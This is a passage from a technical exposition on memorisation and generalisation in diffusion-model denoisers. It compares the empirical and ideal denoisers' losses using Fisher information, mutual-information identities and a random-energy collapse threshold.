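The order may not hold for a single small training set. Suppose the two training numbers are −2 and +2. At $\sigma$ = 0.5 the ideal denoiser's training loss is then 0.32, although its test loss is still 0.20. At very high noise the empirical denoiser returns roughly 0, so its training loss is near 4, while the ideal denoiser's test loss never exceeds 1. The order holds for the pair −1 and +1 in the table only because the pair's mean square equals the true variance.

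Chance effects of this kind quickly become negligible as the training set grows. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 standard normal coordinates each, the ideal denoiser's training loss at $\sigma$ = 0.5 is 0.2 per coordinate and varies between training sets by only about 0.000005.

The ideal denoiser's train-test gap is zero on average. The empirical denoiser's train-test gap is, on average, the sum of the two distances between the denoisers, which is 0.13 + 0.23 = 0.36 in the example. Only the 0.23 is the gap between the two denoisers' test losses. The other 0.13 is how far the empirical denoiser's training loss falls below the ideal denoiser's on average. A large train-test gap therefore overstates how much worse a denoiser is than the ideal one.

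### The gap as a difference between scores

Tweedie's formula, which Beyler and Bach (2025), in *Optimal Denoising in Score-Based Generative Models*, state in the same units as here, holds for both distributions. Subtracting one version from the other removes the input $y$ and leaves the scores:

$$D_{\text{emp}}(y) - D_{\text{ideal}}(y) = \sigma^2 \big( \nabla \log \hat p_\sigma(y) - \nabla \log p_\sigma(y) \big).$$

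Squaring this and averaging over noisy new examples gives the test-loss gap,

$$L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{emp}}) - L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) = \sigma^4\, J(p_\sigma \,\|\, \hat p_\sigma), \qquad J(p\,\|\,q) = \int p\, \Big\| \nabla \log \frac{p}{q} \Big\|^2 dy .$$

The quantity $J$ is the relative Fisher information. It is zero when the two densities are equal, and large when the slopes of their logarithms differ where $p$ is high. The second density in the formula is the kernel density estimate from the previous section, with bandwidth $\sigma$. The test-loss gap therefore measures how much the slope of this estimate's log density differs from that of the true distribution blurred by the same amount.

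Relative Fisher information is not symmetric. Exchanging the densities gives the difference between the two training losses,

$$L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) - L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}}) = \sigma^4\, J(\hat p_\sigma \,\|\, p_\sigma).$$

In the two-point example at $\sigma$ = 0.5, $J(p_\sigma\|\hat p_\sigma)$ is 3.6 and $J(\hat p_\sigma\|p_\sigma)$ is 2.1. Farghly and colleagues use the second, training-side direction in their simplest lower bound, so their result does not directly give the size of the test-loss gap. They show that if the true density is reasonably smooth, $J(\hat p_\sigma\|p_\sigma)$ grows without limit as the noise vanishes. At low noise, the ideal denoiser leaves its input nearly unchanged, so its training loss is about $d\sigma^2$, while the empirical denoiser returns the right training example and has almost no loss. Dividing the difference by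 $\sigma^4$ gives a divergence of about $d/\sigma^2$.

The test-side divergence $J(p_\sigma\|\hat p_\sigma)$ grows faster still as the noise decreases. At low noise the empirical denoiser returns the training example nearest to a new example, so its test loss tends to the mean squared distance from a new example to its nearest training example. For the two training points this limit is 0.40. The ideal denoiser's loss goes to zero, so the test-loss gap also tends to 0.40, and the divergence grows like $0.40/\sigma^4$.

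Theoretical papers often report a score error instead of a denoising loss. Farghly and colleagues note that, in the same units, the two differ only by a constant, both on the training set and on the true distribution. The constant is the ideal denoiser's loss on new data and the empirical denoiser's loss on the training set. A score error of zero can therefore mean a perfect fit to the true distribution or a perfect copy of the training set, depending on which score a paper uses as its reference.

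### The training loss adds up to ln n

The loss at a single noise level depends on the shape of the data, but the sum of the losses over all noise levels is much simpler with the right weights. The natural variable is the signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$, which is zero for pure noise and infinite for a clean example.

The mutual information between $x$ and $y$ is the average amount by which seeing $y$ reduces the uncertainty about $x$. Its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005), in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, proved that for every distribution of $x$ with finite variance,

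$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\, I(x; y) = \frac{1}{2} \min_D L_\sigma(D).$$

Their most transparent proof raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a tiny amount $\delta$. This is equivalent to keeping the old noisy copy $y$ and adding a second, independent observation of $x$ with extremely strong noise. Such a weak observation provides $\delta/2$ nats of information per unit of variance in the observed quantity, whatever the shape of its distribution. Since $y$ is already known, the remaining variance is the posterior variance of $x$, and its average over $y$ is the smallest possible denoising loss.

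Now let $x$ be one of $n$ different training examples, each with probability $1/n$. The smallest possible loss is then the empirical denoiser's training loss. At $\gamma = 0$ the noisy copy contains no information. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity it identifies the training example completely, which takes $\ln n$ nats. Integrating from one end to the other gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}})\, d\gamma = \ln n .$$

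The right-hand side contains neither the dimension nor the positions of the examples. Moving the two points from −1 and +1 to −2 and +2 shifts the loss curve towards higher noise, but the area remains $\ln 2$ = 0.69. Guo and colleagues prove this invariance for a single coordinate and remark that their results extend to vectors. They also remark that the invariance is not evident from estimation theory alone. If the training set contains exact duplicates, $\ln n$ is replaced by the entropy of an example drawn uniformly from the set, which is smaller.

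There is an equivalent form in the units that many networks use. The noise-prediction error is $L/\sigma^2$, and changing variables turns the identity into

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}})}{\sigma^2}\; d(\ln \sigma) = \ln n .$$

If we plot the empirical denoiser's noise-prediction error, summed over coordinates, against the logarithm of the noise level, the area under the curve is exactly $\ln n$ for $n$ training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the area is 10.8. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have an error of 3,072 at every noise level.

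The identity also limits the loss at each single noise level. The smallest possible loss can only fall as $\gamma$ rises, so the area up to any $\gamma$ is at least $\gamma$ times half the loss there. Since that area cannot exceed $\ln n$,

$$L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}}) \le 2\sigma^2 \ln n .$$

With the standard deviation of 0.5 that Karras and colleagues assume, the total variance of an image is 768. For 50,000 images, the bound is half of that at $\sigma$ = 4.2 and less than 3% of it at $\sigma$ = 1. Mirafzali and Marinescu report a measurement in which the exact flow-matching velocity already points towards a single image at a noise level close to $\sigma$ = 4.2.

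For continuous data, the area under the ideal denoiser's loss curve has no such limit. If the coordinates are standard normal, the loss is $1/(1+\gamma)$ per coordinate, and half the area up to $\gamma$ is $\tfrac12 \ln(1+\gamma)$, which grows without bound. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, this is 0.80 nats per coordinate, or about 2,470 nats for an example with 3,072 coordinates. Identifying one example among 50,000 takes only 10.8 nats. A noisy copy therefore contains far more information than the empirical denoiser needs to find its source, so the empirical denoiser's training loss is practically zero at noise levels where the ideal denoiser still makes sizeable errors.

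*Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (Aharoni and Pfister, 2026) extends the area identity for data with finitely many possible values to other kinds of noise, such as hiding some of the symbols in a text. It shows that the total is still the entropy of the data, although the quantity integrated is no longer a squared error. For a training set of $n$ distinct items, the total is again $\ln n$.

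### The test-loss gap adds up to a KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over draws from $p$. It is zero if the distributions agree, and infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to a set of outcomes that has zero probability under $q$. By a 2010 result of Verdú, as stated in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012), the divergence is half the integral, over all signal-to-noise ratios, of the extra squared error from using the posterior mean for $q$ when the data follow $p$.

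If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the training set, the extra error is the test-loss gap. *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2011) gives the version that stops at a finite noise level, which is the more useful one here:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\sigma \,\|\, \hat p_\sigma) = \frac{1}{2} \int_0^{1/\sigma^2} \big[ L^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{emp}}) - L^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) \big]\, d\gamma .$$

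The losses inside the integral are those at the noise level $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. The left side is the divergence between the noisy true distribution and the kernel density estimate. It equals the test-loss gap accumulated over all noise levels above $\sigma$, so a sampler that stops at $\sigma$ avoids the gap accumulated below it. Substituting the Fisher identity turns the divergence into half the integral of $J(p_\sigma\|\hat p_\sigma)$ over the noise variance, because the factor $\sigma^4$ in the gap cancels against the change of variable from $\gamma$ to $\sigma^2$.

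Without a lower limit on the noise, the integral is infinite for continuous data. The noise-free training set gives probability only to the training examples, and the true distribution practically never produces one of them exactly. This also follows from the loss curves, because the gap between them tends to a positive constant at low noise, and the integral of a positive constant over an unlimited range of $\gamma$ is infinite.

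Digital images are discrete, since each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. For finite data such as these, Aharoni and Pfister show that half the area under the test loss itself is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$ over draws from $p$. If the source can produce even one image that is missing from the training set, $q$ is zero at that image, so the cross-entropy and the area under the empirical denoiser's test loss are still infinite.

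The infinity depends on measuring the KL divergence in this direction with no noise left, and does not imply an infinite gap at any single noise level. At every positive $\sigma$, the blurred training set gives positive density to every possible input, and the divergence is finite if the data have finite variance. How fast the divergence shrinks as the training set grows depends strongly on the dimension.

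### A Gaussian in many dimensions

The two-point example understates what happens with images, because one dimension leaves little room for two denoisers to disagree. Suppose instead that an example has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, that $d$ is large, and that the number of training examples is of the same order. At $\sigma$ = 0.5 the losses per coordinate are approximately:

| Denoiser | Training loss | Test loss |
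|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 0 | 2 |
| Ideal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always answer the mean | 1 | 1 |

The ideal denoiser again multiplies its input by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.8 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Shrinking the true signal by a fifth adds 0.04 to the loss, and the remaining noise adds $0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.16$. The total of 0.2 matches Guo and colleagues' general formula, $1/(1+\gamma)$, at $\gamma = 4$.

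On the training set, the empirical denoiser nearly always identifies the source, because in high dimension the source has far more weight than the other training points. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining training loss is exponentially small in a power of $d$.

The empirical denoiser has a test loss of 2, ten times the ideal denoiser's 0.2. It does worse on new examples than a denoiser that ignores its input and always returns the same answer, which has a loss of 1. Returning the noisy input unchanged would give a loss of 0.25.

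The test-loss gap of 1.8 and the training-loss difference of 0.2 both fit the decompositions. On a noisy new example, the empirical denoiser returns a training example nearly at right angles to the input, so its squared distance from the ideal output is the sum of the two outputs' squared lengths, 1 + 0.8. On a noisy training example, it returns the original clean example, which is much closer to the ideal output. Dividing these differences by $\sigma^4$ gives a relative Fisher information of 28.8 per coordinate in the test direction and 3.2 in the training direction.

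The ideal denoiser's loss varies with the noise level, but in this limit the empirical denoiser's test loss is 2 at every fixed $\sigma$. Integrating the gap gives a KL divergence of $1/\sigma^2 - \tfrac12 \ln(1 + 1/\sigma^2)$ nats per coordinate, which is 3.2 at $\sigma$ = 0.5 and 97.7 at $\sigma$ = 0.1. Almost all of this divergence comes from low noise levels.

### Where the factor of two comes from

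A new example $x$ has nothing to do with any particular training example, yet the softmax still gives nearly all the weight to one of them. If that example is $x_\star$, the squared error is

$$\|x_\star - x\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|x_\star\|^2 - 2\langle x_\star, x\rangle .$$

In high dimension each squared length is close to $d$ and the inner product is of much smaller order, so the error is about $2d$. The constant answer 0 has an error of $\|x\|^2$, which is about $d$. The empirical denoiser's error is about twice as large because it returns one training example, whose squared length adds another $d$.

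That the weights really do collapse onto one example needs a proof. It is not enough that they do so on noisy training examples, where the true source has an enormous advantage. With a new example there is no true source among the candidates, and many training examples are almost equally far away. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues supply the argument in an appendix. In the notation used here, the logarithm of the weight on $x_i$ is, up to a constant shared by all examples,

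$$S_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big( \langle x_i, x\rangle + \sigma \langle x_i, z\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i\|^2 \Big).$$

They first show that with very high probability all training examples have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal. They then hold the new example and the training set fixed and let only the noise $z$ vary. The scores $S_i$ are then jointly Gaussian and almost uncorrelated, with a spread of order $\sqrt d$. This large spread suggests that the highest score will usually be well above the second highest.

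The proof splits the training examples at random into two equal halves. The two highest-scoring examples land in different halves at least half of the time, and when they do, a narrow gap between their scores is a near-tie between the best scores of the two halves. An inequality for maxima of Gaussian variables bounds the probability of such a near-tie. The highest score therefore exceeds the second highest by more than a fixed multiple of $\ln d$, except with a probability of order $(\ln d)^{3/2}/\sqrt d$. Softmax weights are exponentials of the scores, so with a lead of that size, the combined weight of all the other examples is vanishingly small.

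Expanding the squared distance between $x$ and the output gives the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. The output's squared length is close to $d$ because the output is nearly a single training example. The inner product is at most the largest inner product between $x$ and any training example, which is of order $\sqrt{d \ln n}$ and becomes negligible after division by $d$, leaving only the two squared lengths.

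The theorem uses different units. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues shrink the clean example by a factor $\rho$, add noise of standard deviation $s$, with $\rho^2 + s^2 = 1$, and measure the error in the predicted noise. Their limit is $2\rho^2/s^2$ times the average variance per coordinate. Multiplying by $s^2/\rho^2$ converts it to the error in the predicted clean example, which is 2 for variance 1. At the table's noise level, the value before conversion is 8. They also show that a kernel model of a very wide network reaches the same limit after extremely long training, if its estimates are kept within a bounded region that contains the training examples.

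The test loss approaches its limit of 2 slowly. Because the selected training example is the one that best matches the noisy input, it overlaps with $x$ slightly more than a random example does and tends to have a slightly smaller norm. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 normal coordinates, accounting for these two effects gives an estimated test loss of about 1.8 at $\sigma$ = 0.5, which is still nine times the ideal denoiser's loss.

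The theorem assumes that $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, that the noise level stays fixed, and that the data have mean zero and an average variance per coordinate that does not shrink to zero. It also assumes a log-Sobolev inequality with a constant that does not grow with the dimension, which keeps smooth functions of a random example close to their averages. The distribution need not be Gaussian and may have several peaks, but its variance must be spread over a number of directions proportional to $d$.

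Photographs do not satisfy the last requirement well. Much of their variance lies in a few directions, such as overall brightness and broad areas of colour, which remain visible even in a very noisy copy. The nearest training photograph will usually resemble the new one in these respects, so the two errors overlap and the empirical denoiser's test loss should fall below twice the variance.

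## How many training examples it takes to close the gap

With a single training example, the empirical denoiser returns that example whatever the input. Its training loss is therefore zero at every noise level, and its test loss is the mean squared distance between two independent examples, which is twice the variance of the data. As the number of training examples $n$ increases at a fixed noise level, the training loss rises and the test loss falls. With unlimited examples, the training set becomes indistinguishable from the true distribution, and both losses equal the ideal denoiser's loss.

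The smallest possible training loss, averaged over training sets, never decreases as the number of examples $n$ grows. For any denoiser, the training loss on $n$ examples equals the average of the $n$ losses that each leave one example out. A single denoiser cannot make this average lower than $n$ separate denoisers can, each fitted to one of the smaller sets. Averaged over training sets, the loss of those separate denoisers is the smallest possible loss for $n-1$ examples.

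A similar argument applies to the test loss, but only when the loss is summed over noise levels. The blurred training set $\hat p_\sigma$ is the average of its $n$ leave-one-out versions, and the KL divergence is convex, so $\mathrm{KL}(p_\sigma\|\hat p_\sigma)$ cannot rise on average as $n$ grows. This divergence is half the test-loss gap accumulated over all signal-to-noise ratios up to $1/\sigma^2$. At a single noise level, the gap is proportional to a relative Fisher information, which Wibisono and colleagues note is convex in its first argument but not in its second. The blurred training set is the second argument, so convexity does not rule out a small rise in the gap at one noise level.

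### Where the two losses meet

By the area identity from the previous section, half the area under the ideal denoiser's loss, up to the signal-to-noise ratio $1/\sigma^2$, is the mutual information $I(x;y)$ between a clean example and its noisy copy. Half the area under the empirical denoiser's training loss over the same range is at most $\ln n$. As the noise decreases, the training loss can therefore match the ideal loss only until the mutual information reaches $\ln n$. At lower noise levels, the training loss must fall below the ideal loss.

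We can see the same limit in the softmax weights. Take a noisy copy of a training example, $y = x_1 + \sigma z$. Before normalisation, the true source has weight $S = e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$, and its $n-1$ rivals together have weight

$$R = \sum_{j=2}^{n} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The rivals are independent draws from the true distribution. If we hold $y$ fixed and average over them, each contributes $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}\,p_\sigma(y)$. Dividing by the weight of the source gives

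$$\ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[R \mid y]}{S} = \ln (n-1) - \ln\frac{\mathcal{N}(y;\,x_1,\sigma^2 I)}{p_\sigma(y)} .$$

The last term measures how much better $x_1$ explains $y$ than a random example does, and its average is the mutual information $I(x;y)$. When $\ln n$ is well below $I(x;y)$, the average total weight of the other examples is far smaller than the weight of $x_1$. A positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, so $x_1$ has nearly all the weight and the training loss is close to zero.

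The opposite case, where $\ln n$ exceeds $I(x;y)$, is harder. The rivals' total is then larger than $S$ on average, but it may not be larger for a typical training set. A rival extremely close to $y$ contributes so much that it can dominate the average even if almost no training set contains one.

### The random energy model

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) answers this question using the random energy model, which physicists introduced as a simple model of glass. The model has an enormous number of states with independent random energies, and the probability of a state is proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$ at temperature 1. When the energies vary little, the probability is spread over a great many states. As they vary more, nearly all of it becomes concentrated on a handful of the lowest-energy states, which physicists call condensation.

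Here the states are the rival training examples, and the energy of $x_j$ is $\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Biroli and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together with $\ln n/d$ fixed, so the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. Low energies contribute more per example, but fewer examples have them. The balance between these two effects falls at an energy of about $d/2$, which is also the energy of the true source. The probability that a random example has so low an energy is about $e^{-I(x;y)}$, so a training set contains about

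$$n\, e^{-I(x;y)}$$

examples that explain $y$ as well as the true source does.

If this number is large, the rivals' total is close to its average and swamps the source. If it is far below one, such rivals do not exist in a typical training set, and the source wins. The change happens at

$$\ln n = I(x;y).$$

The same count applies to a noisy copy of a new example. Above the threshold, the empirical denoiser averages over many plausible sources, and the average approaches the ideal denoiser's output. Below it, no training example is a plausible source, so the weight goes to the few that are least implausible. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that condensation occurs at the same noise level at which the true source comes to outweigh the other training examples. It also shows that the KL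 divergence per coordinate between the blurred true distribution and the blurred training set is zero to leading order above the threshold and positive below it. Since that divergence is obtained by adding up the test-loss gap over noise levels, the gap per coordinate is also zero to leading order above the threshold.

Biroli and colleagues also give a geometric argument. In high dimension, a distribution with entropy $h$ fills a volume of about $e^h$. The noisy copies of one training example fill a thin shell whose volume is the exponential of the noise entropy, and $n$ separate shells fill $n$ times that volume. Collapse begins when the shells together no longer fill the region where noisy new data lie. Setting the two volumes equal shows that $\ln n$ is the entropy of $y$ minus the entropy of the noise, which is again the mutual information.

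The argument meets the standard of rigour of theoretical physics rather than mathematics. However, *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) derives the same threshold under mild assumptions and extends it to denoisers that receive only part of the noisy image.

### The threshold for independent coordinates

If the $d$ coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, the mutual information is $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)$. Setting it equal to $\ln n$ gives

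$$n = \Big(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{d/2}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{n^{2/d}-1}.$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the collapse threshold. Biroli and colleagues write the result as a time, because their noise grows while the clean example shrinks, and $\sigma^2 = e^{2t}-1$ converts the time to a noise level. They derive the result for a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, but the distance between the clusters does not appear in it, because knowing which cluster an example belongs to gives at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information, which is negligible next to a quantity that grows with $d$.

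| Coordinates | $\sigma_c$ with 50,000 examples | Examples needed for $\sigma_c$ = 1 | Examples needed for $\sigma_c$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 32 | about $10^{10}$ |
| 30 | 0.97 | about 33,000 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 100 | 2.0 | about $10^{15}$ | about $10^{100}$ |
| 3,072 | 11.9 | about $10^{462}$ | about $10^{3079}$ |

In ten dimensions, 50,000 examples keep the empirical denoiser close to the ideal one until the noise falls to about a third of the variation in the data. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, collapse begins when the noise is twelve times the variation in the data. Lowering that threshold to $\sigma = 1$ would require about $e^{1065}$ examples. Farghly and colleagues' sample-size bound, which applies to any denoiser with small training and test losses, also grows exponentially with the dimension.

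The threshold is sharp only in the limit. The log ratio whose average is the mutual information has a variance of $d/(1+\sigma^2)$. With 3,072 coordinates and $\sigma$ = 1, its mean is 1,065 and its standard deviation is 39, so almost all noisy copies behave alike. At $\sigma$ = 11.9, the mean is only 10.8 and the standard deviation is 4.6, so the source image outweighs the other training images in roughly half of the draws. The mean is two standard deviations above $\ln n$ only once $\sigma$ has fallen to about 7.9. For images with a standard deviation of 0.5, as Karras and colleagues assume, these two noise levels become 5.9 and 3.9. Bertrand and colleagues found that the exact flow-matching velocity on CIFAR-10 points towards a single image once the noise level has fallen to about 4, which agrees with the lower end of this range.

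Training examples begin to attract the sampler even earlier. Achilli and colleagues calculate an onset noise level, below which a path that started exactly at a training example would stay near it. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates of unit variance, their condition gives $\sigma$ = 16.8. At this level, typical noisy inputs are too far from any training example to be drawn toward it, so most paths settle on one only at the collapse threshold.

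### The losses on the way to the threshold

The random energy model also gives the test loss below the threshold. For independent standard normal coordinates, the nearest training examples become better matches to $y$ as $n$ grows, at a rate we can calculate from the normal distribution. To leading order in $d$, the result depends on an auxiliary number $u$:

$$\frac{\ln n}{d} = \frac12\Big[\frac{1+\sigma^2}{u^2} - \frac1u + \ln\frac{u}{u-1}\Big], \qquad \frac{L_\sigma^{\text{test}}(D_{\text{emp}})}{d} = 2 - \frac{3+\sigma^2}{u} + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{u^2}.$$

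The quantity $u-1$ is the noise variance we would have to put into the softmax, for the same input, before its weights spread over a large number of examples. It is infinite when $\ln n/d$ is zero and equals the actual variance $\sigma^2$ at the threshold. For 3,072 coordinates and $\sigma$ = 1, the losses per coordinate are:

| Training examples | $\ln n$ | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
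| 50,000 | 10.8 | 0 | 1.79 |
| $10^{100}$ | 230 | 0 | 1.15 |
| $10^{200}$ | 461 | 0 | 0.88 |
| $10^{300}$ | 691 | 0 | 0.70 |
| $10^{400}$ | 921 | 0 | 0.57 |
| $10^{463}$ or more | 1,066 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The training loss stays near zero until the threshold, then jumps toward the ideal loss of 0.5, while the test loss falls to that value gradually. The test loss starts near 2, the value that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove for training sets whose size is proportional to the dimension. It does not drop below 1, the loss from always outputting the mean, until there are about $10^{150}$ examples.

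The test loss falls for two reasons. First, with more training examples, the best match is closer to the new example. Second, near the threshold, several examples share the weight, and averaging them cancels part of their errors. The expected sum of the squared weights is $1-\sigma^2/(u-1)$, which is 1 if a single example has all the weight and near 0 if a great many share it. The sum is 0.94 for 50,000 examples and 0.49 for $10^{200}$. Just below the threshold it is nearly zero, so the output is close to the posterior mean even though the source of a noisy training example can still be identified.

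### Checking the threshold numerically

Biroli and colleagues test the theory with the excess entropy, which they define as $\ln n$ minus the mutual information, all divided by $d$. It is positive at high noise and reaches zero at the collapse threshold. They estimated it from 20,000 examples drawn from Gaussian mixtures of several dimensions. The measured curves followed the formula, even in moderate dimensions.

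They then trained neural networks on small image sets, where a large network can come close to the empirical denoiser. The sets were 2,000 ImageNet photographs at 16 × 16 pixels, 2,000 at 32 × 32, and 200 images with 12,288 coordinates each from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. For each set, they ran a noise-injecting sampler down to a chosen noise level, duplicated the unfinished image, and let the two copies continue with independent noise. Copies made at high noise ended at different training images, while copies made at low noise ended at the same one. They also recorded the last moment at which the nearest training image changed along each path. On average, this moment was close to the point where the excess entropy reached zero, and about 60% of the pairs that split there ended at the same image.

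This is good evidence about when a sampler settles on one training image. It is weaker evidence for the other half of the theory, that the empirical denoiser agrees with the ideal one above the threshold. The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so Biroli and colleagues had to estimate the entropy from the training set. A comparison with the true distribution is possible only for the Gaussian mixtures.

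The random energy account also extends to discrete data. Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, study examples made of +1s and −1s, with noise that flips signs at random. They again find collapse at a condensation transition, and they check the prediction in simulations and on a real dataset of film tags. The information criterion implies that a training set with many more than $2^d$ examples never collapses, because a list of $d$ signs contains at most $d\ln 2$ nats. With continuous data, every finite training set collapses at some noise level, because the information in a noisy copy grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

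### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so the numbers for 3,072 independent coordinates may not apply to photographs. Many researchers assume the manifold hypothesis, which says that images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Researchers often build test data with this structure by mapping $k$ independent normal variables into $d$ dimensions with a random matrix, and sometimes then applying a nonlinear function such as tanh to each coordinate.

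If the surface is flat, the effect on the softmax is simple. Noise perpendicular to the surface adds the same amount to the squared distance from $y$ to every training example, so it cancels. Only the $k$ directions within the surface carry information about the source. If each of them has variance $s^2$, the threshold becomes

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{s^2}{n^{2/k}-1}.$$

The exponent now contains the intrinsic dimension $k$ instead of the number of pixels $d$, so the required number of examples grows exponentially with $k$. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) obtains this result for a flat surface with $s^2 = 1$. For curved surfaces, it derives an equation from the theory of generalised linear models and solves it numerically. Achilli and colleagues reach similar results for flat and tanh surfaces with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique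 from statistical physics.

How much this helps depends on $s^2$, and the two papers scale it differently. Achilli and colleagues keep the variance of every visible coordinate at 1, so the total variance $d$ is concentrated in $k$ directions and $s^2 = d/k$. George and colleagues' formula gives each direction within the surface a variance of 1, so the data shrink as $k$ falls. With $d$ = 3,072 and 50,000 examples, the thresholds are:

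| Intrinsic dimension $k$ | $\sigma_c$, total variance fixed at 3,072 | $\sigma_c$, variance 1 per direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 300 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 9.8 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

For a given collection of images, the right comparison holds the total variance fixed, because that variance depends on the pixel values and is the same whether the images fill the whole space or lie on a low-dimensional surface. With the total fixed, reducing the dimension from about 3,000 to 30 lowers the threshold by less than a fifth.

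The reason is that when $k$ is much larger than $2\ln n$, the term $n^{2/k}-1$ is close to $2\ln n/k$, and the intrinsic dimension drops out:

$$\sigma_c^2 \approx \frac{\text{total variance}}{2\ln n}.$$

A low intrinsic dimension makes a large difference only when $k$ is comparable to $2\ln n$ or smaller. For 50,000 examples, $2\ln n$ is 21.6.

Real data also vary more in some directions than in others. For normal data with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the mutual information is $\tfrac12\sum_j \ln(1+\lambda_j/\sigma^2)$, and a few high-variance directions can supply much of it. *Losing dimensions* (2024) finds that collapse happens at higher noise along directions with more variance, so the training set appears to lose dimensions one group at a time. But uneven variances need not lower the overall threshold much. If the total variance is 768, as for CIFAR-10 images with a standard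 deviation of 0.5, and $\lambda_j$ falls as $1/j$, the information reaches $\ln 50{,}000$ at $\sigma$ = 5.5, compared with 5.9 for equal variances.

### Rates at a fixed dimension

Statisticians usually ask instead how fast the error falls as $n$ grows with the dimension fixed. At a fixed noise level, the rate looks encouraging. The numerator and denominator of the empirical denoiser are both averages over $n$ independent examples, so their squared errors fall as $1/n$. For a standard normal in one dimension, the test-loss gap also approaches $1/n$. At $\sigma = 1$, 100 examples leave a gap of about 0.01, compared with an ideal loss of 0.5.

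In higher dimensions the factor in front of $1/n$ becomes the obstacle. Wibisono and colleagues consider distributions with thin tails and a smooth score. At noise variance $h = \sigma^2$, they bound the squared score error of a modified empirical denoiser by roughly

$$\frac{1}{n\,h^{1+d/2}},$$

apart from constants that depend on the dimension and powers of $\ln n$. Halving the noise level multiplies this by $2^{d+2}$, which is about 4,000 in ten dimensions. Their proof also requires $h$ to be at least of order $n^{-2/d}\ln n$. Except for the logarithm, this is where the random energy argument puts the collapse threshold at low noise, since $\sigma_c \approx n^{-1/d}$ when $n^{2/d}$ is large.

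The modification affects inputs far from all the training examples. The score of the blurred training set is the gradient of its density divided by the density itself, so where the density is tiny, a small error in it causes a large error in the score. Wibisono and colleagues therefore never let the denominator fall below $n^{-2}$. They can then apply a theorem from empirical Bayes statistics that bounds the score error by the distance between the two blurred densities.

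An estimate of the clean distribution's score also has error from the blur. This part of the squared error grows in proportion to $h$, while the part from the finite training set shrinks as $h$ grows. The two balance at $h = n^{-2/(d+4)}$, which gives the slow rate $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ mentioned earlier. That rate is essentially optimal, so a bad formula does not fully explain the exact empirical denoiser's poor performance. The proof of optimality holds $d$ fixed, though, and Wibisono and colleagues note that a rigorous bound for dimensions that grow with $n$ remains an open question.

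Achilli and colleagues calculate the noise level at which the blurred training set comes closest, in KL divergence, to the clean distribution. In their high-dimensional limit, this level is always below the collapse threshold, where each sampling path already leads to a single training example. A sampler that stopped at this level would have the best density estimate available to it, but each output would still be a noisy copy of a training example.

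A low intrinsic dimension improves these rates, but the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with that dimension. In *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Shen, Hsieh and He cite a classical rate of $n^{-1/k}$, up to logarithms, for estimating a full distribution on a $k$-dimensional surface from $n$ examples. At that rate, halving the error takes about $2^k$ times as many examples, which is 32 times as many for $k = 5$ and about a million times as many for $k = 20$.

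### Are images low-dimensional enough?

The manifold hypothesis holds that images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. If that surface had only a handful of dimensions, 50,000 photographs might cover it well enough for the empirical denoiser's weighted average to generalise. The collapse threshold of a real image set shows whether 50,000 are enough.

Dodson and colleagues prove a bound that needs no assumption about the distribution. A noisy copy of $x_1$ gives its source a weight of at least $q$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

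$$\sigma \le \frac{\text{distance from } x_1 \text{ to its nearest neighbour}}{b},$$

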